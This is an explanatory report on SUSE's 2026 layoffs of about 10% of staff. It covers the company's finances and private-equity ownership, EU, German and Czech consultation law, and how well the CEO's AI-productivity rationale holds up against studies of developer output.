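# SUSE's 2026 job cuts and the role of AI

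## SUSE and its owners before the cuts

SUSE is an open-source software company with its corporate seat in Luxembourg and its operational base in Nuremberg, Germany. It sells versions of the free operating system Linux to businesses, along with tools and support for running it. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Dirk-Peter van Leeuwen, told staff in an internal memo that the company would cut about 10% of jobs, and he gave automation and AI as a reason. SUSE's owner, the Swedish firm EQT, says the company has more than 1,900 employees (Stan, 2026, *SUSE to cut about 10% of its workforce, citing AI and automation*), so the cuts would affect around 190 people.

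EQT is a private equity firm that runs investment funds, which buy companies, change them and aim to sell them at a profit. It has owned all or most of SUSE since 2019, and in March 2026 Vinn and Crowley of Reuters reported that it was exploring a sale. AI is therefore only one possible cause of job cuts at SUSE. Judging van Leeuwen's explanation requires knowing what SUSE's employees do and how much the company earns and owes.

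### What customers pay for

Linux is free of charge, and the licence on its core, the kernel, lets anyone copy, change and share the code, provided they share the source code too. A bank could download much the same programs that SUSE ships without paying, but its staff would have to choose versions that work together, test them on the bank's machines, watch for security flaws and fix them for as long as the servers run. A seller of enterprise Linux (a version tested, maintained and supported for business customers) does that work once and sells the result to many businesses. Customers subscribe to get updates, fixes and someone to call for help.

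SUSE's main product is SUSE Linux Enterprise Server. In October 2025, the company promised sixteen years of support for version 16, which came out that November. That would extend support past January 2038, when computer clocks that count seconds in 32 bits run out of numbers. SUSE also made the builds "reproducible", so customers can rebuild the system from source and check it against what SUSE shipped without losing their support. This gives customers most of what they would need to manage without SUSE, so the company relies on them choosing to stay.

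S&P Global Ratings' *Marcel LUX IV Assigned B Preliminary Rating On Expected Leveraged Buyout*, a credit assessment from the time of EQT's purchase, listed SUSE's subscriptions and strong cash flow as strengths. It listed as weaknesses the company's small scale, its heavy dependence on one server product and its lack of intellectual property compared with other software companies. Rivals may legally copy most of what SUSE makes. SUSE benefits from the same openness through Multi-Linux Support, a service in which it supports Linux versions that others produce.

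SUSE's other big product is Rancher. Many companies now run their programs in containers, bundles that hold a program and everything it needs, so that it behaves the same on any machine. Kubernetes, which is also free software, starts, stops and moves containers across a group of machines. Rancher lets a company manage many such groups from one place. *SUSECON 25*, an account of SUSE's 2025 customer conference by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that SUSE groups its products into four lines: Linux, "cloud-native" software such as Rancher, edge computing (machines outside the data centre) and AI. SUSE names Walmart, Deutsche Bank and Intel among its customers, and claims that more than 60% of the Fortune 500 use its software for some of their work.

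### The work behind a subscription

Much of the work comes after a release. Programmers all over the world, many of them at other companies, write the programs that make up a Linux system and publish new versions at their own pace. SUSE's engineers choose one version of each program, package it to install cleanly beside the others, and test the whole system. They then keep those versions fixed, because a customer such as a bank does not want its payment servers to change every month. When someone finds a security flaw, SUSE therefore often cannot just send out the newest version of the faulty program. Its engineers have to adapt the fix to the older version the customer is running, test it again and publish it with a notice. SUSE's kernel security update of 2 June 2026, which the company rated "important", covers more than twenty entries in its bug tracker. SUSE does this work for several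 supported versions and promises fixes for a decade or more.

Other staff never touch the code. They answer customers' questions, sell and renew subscriptions, or keep the company's books. A breakdown by job exists for one part of SUSE, in SUSE Software Solutions Germany's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Oktober 2024 und Lagebericht*, the audited accounts of the Nuremberg subsidiary:

| Function | Staff, 31 October 2023 | Staff, 31 October 2024 |
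|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 213 | 204 |
| Sales | 51 | 51 |
| Technical support | 48 | 48 |
| Administration | 26 | 26 |
| Marketing | 23 | 23 |
| Quality management | 16 | 16 |
| Information technology | 14 | 14 |
| Human resources | 6 | 6 |
| Legal | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 399 | 390 |

A little over half of the Nuremberg subsidiary's 390 employees are engineers. The share is probably smaller across the whole group, because Nuremberg is a development centre. The subsidiary does research and development under contract for a sister company in Delaware, SUSE LLC, which pays its costs plus a mark-up. The Nuremberg company has about a fifth of SUSE's staff, going by EQT's total of 1,900.

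### Five owners in thirty years

The software engineer Thomas Fehr and three students, Hubert Mantel, Roland Dyroff and Burchard Steinbild, founded SUSE in 1992. Its name is a German abbreviation for "software and systems development". In 2004 Novell, an American networking company whose main business was shrinking, bought SUSE for about $210 million. *From Novell to $6 Billion* (2026), a history by the open-source news site FOSS Force, treats that sale as the start of SUSE's troubles, and Novell's patent deal with Microsoft two years later as the point where it lost the trust of open-source developers.

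Attachmate, another American software company, took over Novell in 2011 and merged with Britain's Micro Focus in 2014. Attachmate made SUSE a separate business again, so FOSS Force's judgment that it largely neglected SUSE may be a little harsh. Many of the SUSE engineers Novell had laid off while it owned the company were back by June 2012. Under Attachmate and Micro Focus, SUSE also came to depend on SAP, the German maker of business software, whose customers often run SAP's programs on SUSE's Linux.

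EQT agreed to buy SUSE from Micro Focus for $2.535 billion in July 2018 and completed the purchase in March 2019, so published histories give either year. Private equity firms such as EQT usually borrow part of the price, and the company they buy takes on the debt. EQT planned to borrow $945 million for SUSE, about 37% of the price, and pay the rest from its funds.

In 2020 SUSE took on more debt to fund most of its purchase of Rancher Labs, the American start-up behind Rancher. S&P Global Ratings' *Linux Software And Service Provider Marcel Lux IV (SUSE) Outlook Revised* (2020) gives the price as $530 million, while FOSS Force puts it nearer $600 million. S&P expected SUSE to owe about 7.5 times its EBITDA in 2021. EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, is a rough measure of what a company's operations bring in before it pays its lenders.

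EQT listed SUSE in Frankfurt in May 2021 at a value of around €5 billion, below the €7–8 billion it had hoped for. SUSE then paid off about $500 million of its $1.3 billion in loans, according to S&P Global Ratings' *SUSE S.A. Upgraded* (2021). By the 2022 financial year, its debt had fallen to 3.3 times EBITDA.

Sales then weakened and the share price fell sharply. In March 2023 the chief executive, Melissa Di Donato, who had come from SAP, resigned. Van Leeuwen succeeded her. He had spent more than 18 years at Red Hat, SUSE's biggest competitor, running parts of its business in Europe and Asia. On 17 August, only a few months after he started, EQT offered to buy out the other shareholders and take SUSE off the exchange. The offer valued the whole company at €2.72 billion, little more than half its value at the listing. S&P Global Ratings' *Linux Software And Services Provider SUSE 'BB-'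 Rating On CreditWatch Negative* (2023) warned that the plan could add up to €500 million of debt.

S&P Global Ratings then cut SUSE's credit rating to B+, well inside the speculative range. The agency's *Linux Software And Service Provider SUSE Downgraded* predicted that debt would exceed five times EBITDA in the 2023 and 2024 financial years. It expected free cash flow to fall from 18.4% of debt in 2022 to below 10%, and forecast "persistent headwinds" for sales in the short term. When van Leeuwen's first full financial year as chief executive began in November 2023, SUSE had more debt than a year earlier and less cash coming in to repay it.

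### Earnings, debt and headcount

Since the delisting, most press figures on SUSE's finances have been second-hand, although its Luxembourg parent, SUSE S.A., still prepares group accounts with firmer numbers. People who spoke to Vinn and Crowley in March 2026 put revenue at about $800 million and EBITDA at more than $250 million. FOSS Force gives revenue of $700–800 million and about the same EBITDA. At $800 million in revenue, the EBITDA margin is roughly 31%, which does not suggest a company struggling to survive.

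It is harder to tell how much of that goes to lenders. S&P's 2023 forecast is the last firm figure for the debt, but two rough estimates give similar totals. SUSE had about $800 million of loans left after the 2021 repayment, and the delisting added a new term loan of 500 million, which makes about $1.3 billion. Five times an EBITDA of $250 million is $1.25 billion. Both estimates ignore anything SUSE has repaid or borrowed since, and the first mixes currencies. Still, interest on debt of that size would take a large share of the operating profit and give any owner a continuing reason to watch costs.

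The Nuremberg subsidiary's accounts show those costs in more detail. Its revenue of €101 million comes from billing other SUSE companies, so it doesn't measure sales to customers. In the year to October 2024 its staff cost €58.4 million, 11% more than the year before, although the average headcount fell from 405 to 399. That is about €146,000 per employee, including social contributions and pensions. Operating expenses rose by €3.1 million that year, partly because of the higher staff costs, although management had forecast a fall. For the year to October 2025 management again forecast a fall, this time by a low double-digit number of millions of euros. According to the accounts, one reason is that SUSE changed the contracts between its own companies in June 2025, which also lowered the subsidiary's revenue. The forecast is therefore not evidence of a hidden round of job cuts.

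SUSE's headcount figures also need caution. EQT gives "more than 1,900", while another figure puts the number at 2,500 in 2024. If both were right and counted the same people, SUSE would have lost about 600 employees in two years, but the figures come from different sources and may count differently. Firmer evidence shows a much smaller decline. SUSE had nine fewer employees in Nuremberg in October 2024 than a year earlier. The net loss was entirely among engineers, and ordinary turnover could explain it. In September 2026, SUSE took a more deliberate step and asked long-serving staff whether they would take voluntary separation, which offers money or early retirement to employees who agree to leave.

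SUSE's directors had also identified AI as a risk a year before the memo. The Nuremberg accounts, which they signed on 31 October 2025, rank nine main risks for the whole SUSE group in order of importance. The effects of AI come eighth, below product defects and hacking. The directors wrote that AI could raise productivity and efficiency but could also bring job losses and ethical concerns. They did not say whether they meant jobs at SUSE. AI also appears under competition, which ranks third. There the directors wrote that rivals were investing heavily in AI products and that SUSE might lack the resources to keep up. They proposed aiming for niches.

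### The March reorganisation and the reported sale

On 3 March 2026 SUSE reorganised its technology and product departments. According to its release that day, it merged its product and solution engineers into a single team under Rick Spencer, previously head of its Linux business, and went from four business units to six: Linux, cloud native, edge, AI, telecoms and SAP. A new group under Abhinav Puri, a SUSE manager of ten years, took charge of the whole product range and of relations with the open-source community. SUSE also hired Nicholas Dimotakis from Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, to lead technical sales, and Astor Nummelin Carlberg from the lobby group OpenForum Europe to work on "digital sovereignty", the wish of European governments and firms to depend less on American technology.

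SUSE wanted to "enhance engineering output" and argued that a single team would let it move people quickly to wherever the market needed them. It did not mention job cuts, and its announcement of new hires suggested that it wasn't planning any. Pooling engineers in one team makes it easier to see which jobs overlap, but whether SUSE had that in mind in March is a guess.

Six days later, Reuters reported that EQT had hired the investment bank Arma Partners to sound out other private equity investors. Its two unnamed sources said SUSE might sell for between $4 billion and $6 billion, or roughly 16 to 24 times EBITDA. The top of that range would be about double the 2023 valuation. The talks were at an early stage, and EQT might not go through with them. EQT declined to comment, and SUSE told FOSS Force that it "doesn't comment on speculation".

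Software companies were hard to sell at the time because buyers and sellers struggled to agree on prices. Share prices across the industry had fallen because investors feared that new AI tools would displace existing products. Some investors thought SUSE would instead benefit from AI, since companies that build AI applications need an operating system and management software to run them on. FOSS Force also argued that European customers wary of Red Hat's American owner, IBM, might prefer a European supplier.

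No buyer had publicly come forward by the time of the cuts. Stan, writing on 2 November, still named EQT as the owner and reported nothing newer about a sale than the March report. EQT may have dropped the sale, postponed it until prices recover, or continued talks in private.

### The AI that SUSE sells

SUSE sells customers a platform for running AI and adds AI assistants to the server management software they already use. It does not build large AI models of its own. Forrester's *SUSECON 2026* reports the same emphasis at the company's 2026 conference, where there was little about models and much more about running AI within the rules that large organisations have to follow.

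SUSE released SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 in November 2025 and called it the first enterprise Linux to build in agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. This claim overstated what SUSE shipped, which was support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. SUSE labelled that support a "tech preview", its term for something not yet finished. An administrator could connect a language model from any supplier and let it help run the machine.

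ChannelE2E, a trade publication, quotes an analyst's example of how this could be used. An administrator asks which servers a newly published security flaw affects. The system lists them and guides the administrator through the repair using Multi-Linux Manager, SUSE's program for managing large numbers of Linux machines. Without such help, somebody has to look up the affected versions, compare them with an inventory and work out the fix. Spencer promoted the product in the October 2025 release by saying customers could run their systems more efficiently "without having to hire new teams".

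Rancher's paid edition, Rancher Prime, has an AI assistant called Liz, and SUSE has also made enhancements to it generally available. Sugue (2026) reports in *SUSE updates platform to manage AI & Linux workloads* that by 11 November 2026 Liz was working with a set of specialised sub-agents that help to diagnose faults. SUSE told existing customers that they could start automating work immediately with the products they already had, and directed new customers to Rancher Prime, Multi-Linux Manager or both. An IT architect at the Spanish retailer Eroski said he liked being able to choose a different language model for each task.

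SUSE offers SUSE AI Factory, a package developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA, to customers who want to run their own agents. According to SUSE's press release of 22 October 2026, it runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system. Supervising programs monitor the agent's network traffic and let through only what the customer's policy allows. This is meant to stop company data from leaking through an agent.

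All of these products are for other companies' IT departments. Selling an assistant for diagnosing servers does not mean that SUSE uses one to run its own support desk, though someone there has probably tried.

On 27 October 2026 SUSE announced more agentic AI features for its Linux management tools. Two days later, *SUSE lleva la gestión multi-Linux y su IA agéntica a Oracle Cloud* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that Multi-Linux Manager and its agentic workflows were coming to Oracle's cloud service, with a single bill from Oracle. Van Leeuwen sent his memo the following Monday.

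## The job cuts from September to December 2026

SUSE had begun trying to cut staff about six weeks before the memo. In September 2026 it invited employees with more than ten years at the company to resign or retire early. CNews' *Знаменитая Linux-компания, пережившая IPO и приватизацию, предлагает самым опытным работникам уволиться* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the British technology site The Register, reports that, according to one employee, Lisa Sherwell, the executive in charge of personnel, strategy and transformation, got in touch to propose it. Shortly before that, SUSE had held an online staff meeting, broadcast from Singapore, at which senior managers allegedly joked about having passed their own expiry dates.

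SUSE said it was cutting jobs to align its structure with its long-term strategic priorities. That doesn't explain why it approached the longest-serving people first. Cost is one likely reason, since pay tends to rise with service. German employment law may be another. When choosing which of several comparable employees to make redundant, an employer in Germany must weigh their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability, which usually protects long-serving staff. Notice periods also grow with service, to four months after ten years and seven months after twenty. An employee who signs a voluntary agreement normally gives up the chance to contest a dismissal on these grounds.

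The offer carried a risk for SUSE too. Employees largely decide who leaves under a voluntary scheme, so the company could lose people it wanted to keep, such as the engineers who were there when its older, still-supported versions came out. They probably know those versions best.

*V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost*, Sedlák's article for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, reports that few people accepted but doesn't give a number. SUSE then turned to compulsory cuts.

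### The November timetable

Van Leeuwen announced those cuts on the first working day of SUSE's 2027 financial year, which began on 1 November. Stan gives the steps that were to follow:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Van Leeuwen's memo to staff |
| By 4 November | Notice to the employees affected |
| 5 November | Nomination of employee representatives |
| From the week of 9 November | One-to-one meetings |
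| 16 November | Presentation of the 2027 strategy to the rest of the company |

Under this plan, people would learn that their jobs were at stake almost two weeks before their colleagues saw the strategy. Yet according to Inside IT's *Suse streicht weltweit rund 10% der Stellen* (2026), management based the cuts on a review of SUSE's future strategy, the skills it would need and its organisation. Van Leeuwen called the decisions painful but necessary, and told staff that the cuts reflected the company's changing needs, not anyone's talent or commitment.

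SUSE had not posted a statement about the cuts in its online newsroom when Stan wrote on the evening of 2 November. Christian Brauner, a former SUSE employee, called the cuts "pointless churn in the name of profit maximizing" on the social network Mastodon. His post gives his own view and is not evidence of what current staff or SUSE's wider open-source community thought.

The memo gave only a proportion, so reporters calculated the often-repeated figure of 190 jobs from EQT's headcount. Sedlák calculates up to 240 jobs from a workforce of around 2,400, "perhaps slightly fewer". The estimates differ because the headcount figures conflict, and the difference isn't evidence of two versions of the plan.

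Early coverage named neither the roles nor the offices that would lose jobs. IT Reseller's *Suse baut jeden zehnten Arbeitsplatz ab*, published in Switzerland on 3 November, notes that van Leeuwen's message did not identify the areas affected, and Inside IT reported the same day that the locations were also unknown. Both relied on The Register's account of the memo, as Stan did, so neither independently confirms it. Van Leeuwen wrote that modern tools let teams work with less overhead and fewer layers of management, which could mean cuts among managers and administrators or, equally, among engineers or support staff.

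### Fourteen departures in Czechia

The most detailed figures from any SUSE office come from Czechia. Sedlák describes the Czech branch as one of the company's two most important, with software developers, sales staff, managers, data analysts and server administrators. It had 181 employees in September 2026. In early November, anonymous sources told him that 14 people were leaving "so far", 13 of them against their will and one who had resigned earlier.

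Fourteen out of 181 is just under 8%, a little below the 10% planned for the whole company. The Czech branch may have had slightly smaller cuts than others, or more departures may have been still to come. Sedlák does not break the 14 down by job, so here too it is unclear what kind of work SUSE cut.

SUSE's Czech employees had a union by then. ICT Union's *SUSE workers announced union in their workplace* (2026), dated 29 April, announced that they had formed a branch that month. ICT Union organises workers at several technology companies and leaves each branch to deal with its own employer. On the SUSE branch's page, the founders described SUSE as a great place to work and said they wanted to organise before things went wrong. Their main worry was the sale of the company, because "nobody knows what the new owner may do". They also complained that SUSE had pushed through changes to its Prague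 office without properly answering staff feedback.

As of April, ICT Union listed four topics that the SUSE branch wanted to negotiate: pay transparency, office space, benefits and leave, and the use of AI at work. So SUSE's Czech staff were already treating AI as a workplace issue half a year before van Leeuwen cited it as a reason for cutting jobs. The list doesn't show whether they feared losing their jobs to AI or had other concerns, such as monitoring or being made to use particular tools.

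In November the union told Sedlák that SUSE had not met all the requirements of the Czech Labour Code, particularly on consultation, but declined to say more. How serious the complaint is depends on which requirements the union meant, because Czech law, like that of other EU countries, sets different duties for large and small rounds of redundancies.

### Collective consultation under EU law

The rules for large redundancies come from an EU directive of 1998, known as 98/59/EC, which every member state has had to write into its own law. It covers dismissals for reasons that have nothing to do with the individual employee, once they pass a certain number. Member states can choose between two ways of counting. One looks at a period of 30 days and sets the threshold at:

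- 10 redundancies in an establishment with 21 to 99 employees
- 10% of the staff in an establishment with 100 to 299 employees
- 30 redundancies in an establishment with 300 or more.

The other sets a single threshold of 20 redundancies over 90 days, whatever the size of the establishment, which is roughly the site or unit where people work. A company can therefore cut a couple of hundred jobs worldwide and stay under the threshold in most of its offices.

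Above the threshold, the employer has to go through these steps:

1. It opens talks with employee representatives while it is still only considering redundancies, early enough for the talks to make a difference.
2. It tells the representatives in writing why it wants to cut jobs, how many and which kinds, over what period, how it proposes to choose people and how it will calculate any redundancy payments beyond those the law already sets.
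3. The two sides discuss how to avoid some of the redundancies and how to help those who lose their jobs, for example with retraining. They must try to reach an agreement, but the employer can go ahead without one.
4. The employer notifies a public authority, usually the labour office.
5. The redundancies take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notification, which gives the authority time to look for solutions.

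In 2005, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Junk*, a German case, that an employer may give notice of dismissal only after it has finished consulting and has notified the authority. Four years later, in a Finnish case about the computer maker Fujitsu Siemens, it ruled that the duty to consult in a corporate group falls on the subsidiary that employs the people, even if its parent company took the decision. The subsidiary must complete the talks before it dismisses anyone. SUSE is a corporate group, so each European subsidiary that passes its national threshold would have to hold its own talks.

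The Czech Labour Code uses the 30-day count but applies it to the whole employer. For a company with 181 employees, the threshold is 10%, or 19 people. With the 14 departures in Sedlák's figures, SUSE's Czech cuts would not count as a collective redundancy unless at least five more people lost their jobs within the same 30 days.

The union's complaint may still be valid, because Czech employers must also discuss every dismissal with the union beforehand, however few there are, and must inform and consult staff about organisational changes that affect employment. The complaint may well concern these duties. If an employer skips the discussion, a labour inspector can fine the company, but a Czech court cannot declare the dismissal invalid for that reason alone, so the employee still loses the job.

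### Consultation in Germany

German employees generally have more leverage, provided they have a works council. The staff of an establishment elect this body every four years, and it is legally separate from any trade union. Employees have the right to set one up in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, but they don't have to.

Two German laws apply to large redundancies. The first, the Protection Against Dismissal Act, implements the EU directive. It requires the employer to inform the works council in writing, discuss with it how to avoid or limit the dismissals, and then notify the local employment agency, attaching the council's opinion. Dismissals normally cannot take effect until a month after this notification, and the agency can extend the wait to two months. Resignations and termination agreements that the employer has prompted also count towards the threshold at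 which these rules apply.

The second law, the Works Constitution Act, goes further than the directive. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the works council over any major change to the business, including large staff cuts. They negotiate a "reconciliation of interests", which settles whether, when and how the change will happen, and a "social plan", which sets out the employees' compensation, usually severance pay. If the two sides cannot agree, either can call in a conciliation board with a neutral chair. In many cases the board can impose a social plan, and so decide how much the cuts cost, but it cannot stop them.

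If SUSE's Nuremberg subsidiary still has about the 390 employees it had in October 2024, all in one establishment, a 10% cut there would eliminate 39 jobs. The threshold for collective redundancy at an establishment of that size is 26 people within 30 days, so SUSE would have to consult the works council and notify the employment agency. But if SUSE only cut staff and did not otherwise reorganise, the works council could not force a social plan, because that would require at least 59 job losses.

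A works council could still argue that SUSE was making deeper changes to how it operates, in which case the higher threshold would not apply. Van Leeuwen's remarks about structure and flatter reporting lines might support that argument.

In Germany, the employer must also consult the works council about each dismissal after the collective stage. The council has a week to respond. It cannot veto an ordinary redundancy, but a dismissal without this consultation is void, which makes the German rule much stronger than its Czech counterpart.

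The United States, where SUSE also has a subsidiary, requires no such talks. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any lawful reason. The main federal law on large layoffs, the WARN Act, requires companies with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of certain plant closures and mass layoffs. A mass layoff means dismissing at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff at one site, or at least 500 people there regardless of their share. Dismissing 30 people from an office of 300 would trigger the full procedure in Germany but require no notice under the WARN Act, although some American states have stricter rules.

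### How the timetable fits these rules

SUSE planned to tell the affected employees by 4 November and to have representatives nominated the next day. The reports don't make clear whether the first message was a formal notice of dismissal or only told people that their jobs were at risk, with meetings and any dismissals to follow. A formal notice at that point would be a problem anywhere in the EU where the cuts passed the threshold for collective consultation, because consultation has to come first.

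The nomination of representatives does not show which country is involved either. A German works council would normally be in office already. Britain kept its version of the EU rules after leaving the EU, and it requires an employer without a recognised union to let affected staff elect representatives for the purpose. SUSE may have written one general timetable for many offices and left each subsidiary to adapt it to local law.

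The published timetable has no entries about the cuts after 16 November, so it gives little indication of when the process would end. In countries where consultation is compulsory, the talks could easily run past that date.

### Why the final number may differ

Consultation sometimes saves jobs. In October 2026, Inside IT reported that the Swiss telecoms company Sunrise would cut fewer jobs than planned after talks with the union Syndicom and staff representatives. In Czechia, unions at the State Veterinary Administration declared in March that they were ready to strike, and after negotiations in May the employer dropped a planned 6% cut altogether, according to WageIndicator's *Czechia* (2026). But the administration is a public body with established unions, so SUSE's seven-month-old Czech branch could hardly expect the same result.

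The announced number can also be too low. In April 2026, the American telecoms company AT&T announced a restructuring in Košice, Slovakia, that it expected to affect about 250 employees. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, lists the planned loss as 250 to 337 jobs and notes that the union there gave a different account.

SUSE may dismiss fewer people than the number of jobs it cuts, because the cuts could include vacant posts that it decides not to fill, and some employees may move to other roles or resign during the process. The 10% may or may not include the people who accepted the September offer. Van Leeuwen also expected other roles to change over the coming years, so SUSE could hire new people while it dismissed others, and its total staff would then fall by less than a tenth.

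Official filings may not resolve this. Czech employers report collective redundancies to the labour office (ÚP ČR), but the figures may be published only as totals. *Souhrnné údaje k hlášení o hromadném propouštění (HP) zaměstnanců* (2026), a summary from the office's Příbram branch, lists 13 cases and 1,117 affected employees for 2025, grouped by industry and reason. If SUSE cut fewer than 19 jobs in the Czech Republic, it would have had no collective redundancy to report.

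Notice periods will make the job cuts even harder to count. An employee in Nuremberg with twenty years' service who received notice in mid-December 2026 would normally remain employed until the end of July 2027. SUSE's headcount at the end of 2026 could still include many of the people it had decided to let go.

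## What SUSE said about AI and how well it holds up

SUSE's explanation for the November cuts comes from van Leeuwen's memo, which reporters quoted only in part. Put in logical order, the published extracts contain an argument in four steps:

1. AI is changing the whole industry. Van Leeuwen wrote that automation and AI "are fundamentally shifting how software companies operate". AI's abilities, he added, are growing exponentially and forcing SUSE to rethink how it works.
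2. Modern tools already affect daily work at SUSE. They let teams move faster, with less overhead and fewer layers of management.
3. SUSE therefore needs some existing roles much less than before. Others will evolve over the coming years.
4. The company's current structure and cost base will not carry it forward.

Van Leeuwen may not have stated the "therefore" in the third step himself. In the German version that Inside IT published, he writes that the need for some roles has fallen "dadurch", meaning as a result of the tools. Stan quotes the same sentence in English as "The requirement for some existing roles has greatly diminished", without that link. Either the English quotation omits the start of the sentence or the translator added the link. Van Leeuwen probably wanted staff to make the link anyway, since in both articles the sentence comes straight after his remark about the tools.

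The fourth step could be true even if the other three were not, because a company can have high costs for reasons unrelated to AI. In IT Reseller's summary, though, van Leeuwen presented the cost problem as a consequence of AI, saying that SUSE has to adjust its organisation and costs because AI is changing how software companies work.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Van Leeuwen claimed that AI already does some of SUSE's work, that it will soon do more, and that SUSE has to spend less. Each claim could be true without the others, and which ones are true affects the people who stay. If AI has already taken over a task, nobody has to take it on when a colleague leaves. If SUSE only expects AI to take it over, the remaining staff have to do it until the tools are good enough. If the company only needs to save money, some of the work may go undone.

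| Claim | What van Leeuwen wrote | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does some of the work | Tools let teams move faster, and SUSE needs some roles much less | Security fixes or support cases completed per employee, before and after SUSE introduced the tools |
| AI will soon do more | AI's abilities are growing exponentially, and other roles will evolve | A list of the tasks SUSE expects to automate, with dates |
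| SUSE must cut costs | The current structure and cost base will not carry the company forward | Up-to-date group accounts, the interest bill and any savings target |

SUSE published no evidence for any of the three when it announced the cuts. Press accounts of the memo mention no productivity figure, named tool or savings target. Staff may have heard more at the strategy presentation planned for 16 November.

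SUSE's September offer counts somewhat against the first claim because it went to people with long service, whatever their job. If SUSE had known which roles AI had made unnecessary, it would more likely have made the offer to the people in those roles. The figure of about 10% also looks more like a budget target than the result of a role-by-role review, though van Leeuwen may just have rounded the total.

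SUSE also has a commercial interest in saying that AI saves work. When it released version 16 of its server system, it told customers that AI-assisted administration meant "reducing operational overhead", much the same benefit that van Leeuwen described for his own teams. A company that sells such tools may well have tried them early and found them useful, but it would also find it awkward to admit if they had not saved work.

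### Programmers' output at one company

Without figures from SUSE, the best test of the first claim is what AI has done for programmers elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the main code. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

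He and his colleagues had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who took up AI early were already unusually productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. They instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes anything that affected everyone at once, including general pressure from the new target.

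The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI at the level of use developers had reached by April. The true size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

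Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine upkeep. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the added code's value to the company or its customers.

More output per person did not reduce the number of people writing code at this company, either. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level while output per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 1.5 times as many people were submitting code by the end. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before.

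The most relevant result for SUSE is the difference between newer and older code. In projects that the company studied had started since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% when they adopted AI. In older projects it rose by only 12%, which could be due to chance. Much of SUSE's engineering is keeping old versions of programs working, so the lower figure may be the better guide. But the newer projects also used more modern programming technology, which may explain part of the gap. AI also has an advantage with Linux that it lacked with the studied company's private code, because Linux's source code has been public for decades and AI models have almost certainly learned from a great deal of it.

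Code review took up some of the time that AI saved. Each reviewer had to deal with about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not drop suddenly, although that figure would not show slower-acting faults. SUSE has less room to reduce its checks, because customers pay it to make sure that updates will not break their servers.

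### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and work together on code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about as active over the previous twelve weeks. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today probably use it privately.

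The tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that take a task away and finish it alone. The combined effect of all three shrank at each stage towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
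| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, stages at which people still have to review, test and approve what AI has written. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two have to be used in fixed proportions, like a car body and its wheels. Well above one, a company can swap one for the other without much loss.

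A simplified example gives a sense of what 0.25 means. Suppose that finished output *Y* depends equally on the amount of code *C* and on human work *H*, such as testing and approval, and that all three equal 1 before AI arrives. Then:

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people could not test and approve more than they do now. Demirer and colleagues' full model has several such stages in a row, and more of the gain is lost at each one.

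A 10% cut does not require a large productivity gain, so these results are less damaging to van Leeuwen's argument than they may look. Nine people can do the work of ten if each does 11% more. The remaining staff would have to do more if all the cuts fell on one group. If engineers made up half of SUSE's staff and every lost job were theirs, one engineer in five would go and the others would have to do 25% more. The 46% gain that He and colleagues found would easily cover that, but the 12% they found for older code would fall short.

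Van Leeuwen's first claim is therefore plausible for programmers, but it is less clear how well these figures apply to SUSE. Demirer and colleagues left out enterprise software, which is SUSE's market, and could judge quality only indirectly. Neither study measured support staff, sales or administration, where some or most of SUSE's cuts may have fallen. The figures may also understate AI's current effect, because both sets of data stop in the first half of 2026 and AI models have become better at programming since then.

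### Work at a company that sells maintenance

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. SUSE's customers pay largely for stability, so they are even less likely than app users to want more software for its own sake.

This makes the effect of AI on SUSE's staffing hard to predict. The number of security fixes SUSE has to deliver depends mainly on how many flaws people find and how many old versions it has promised to support. If AI halved the time a fix takes, SUSE could therefore need fewer engineers for that work, whereas a company that builds new products could use the saved time to build more of them. By this logic, a maintenance company has more reason than most to cut staff when its tools improve.

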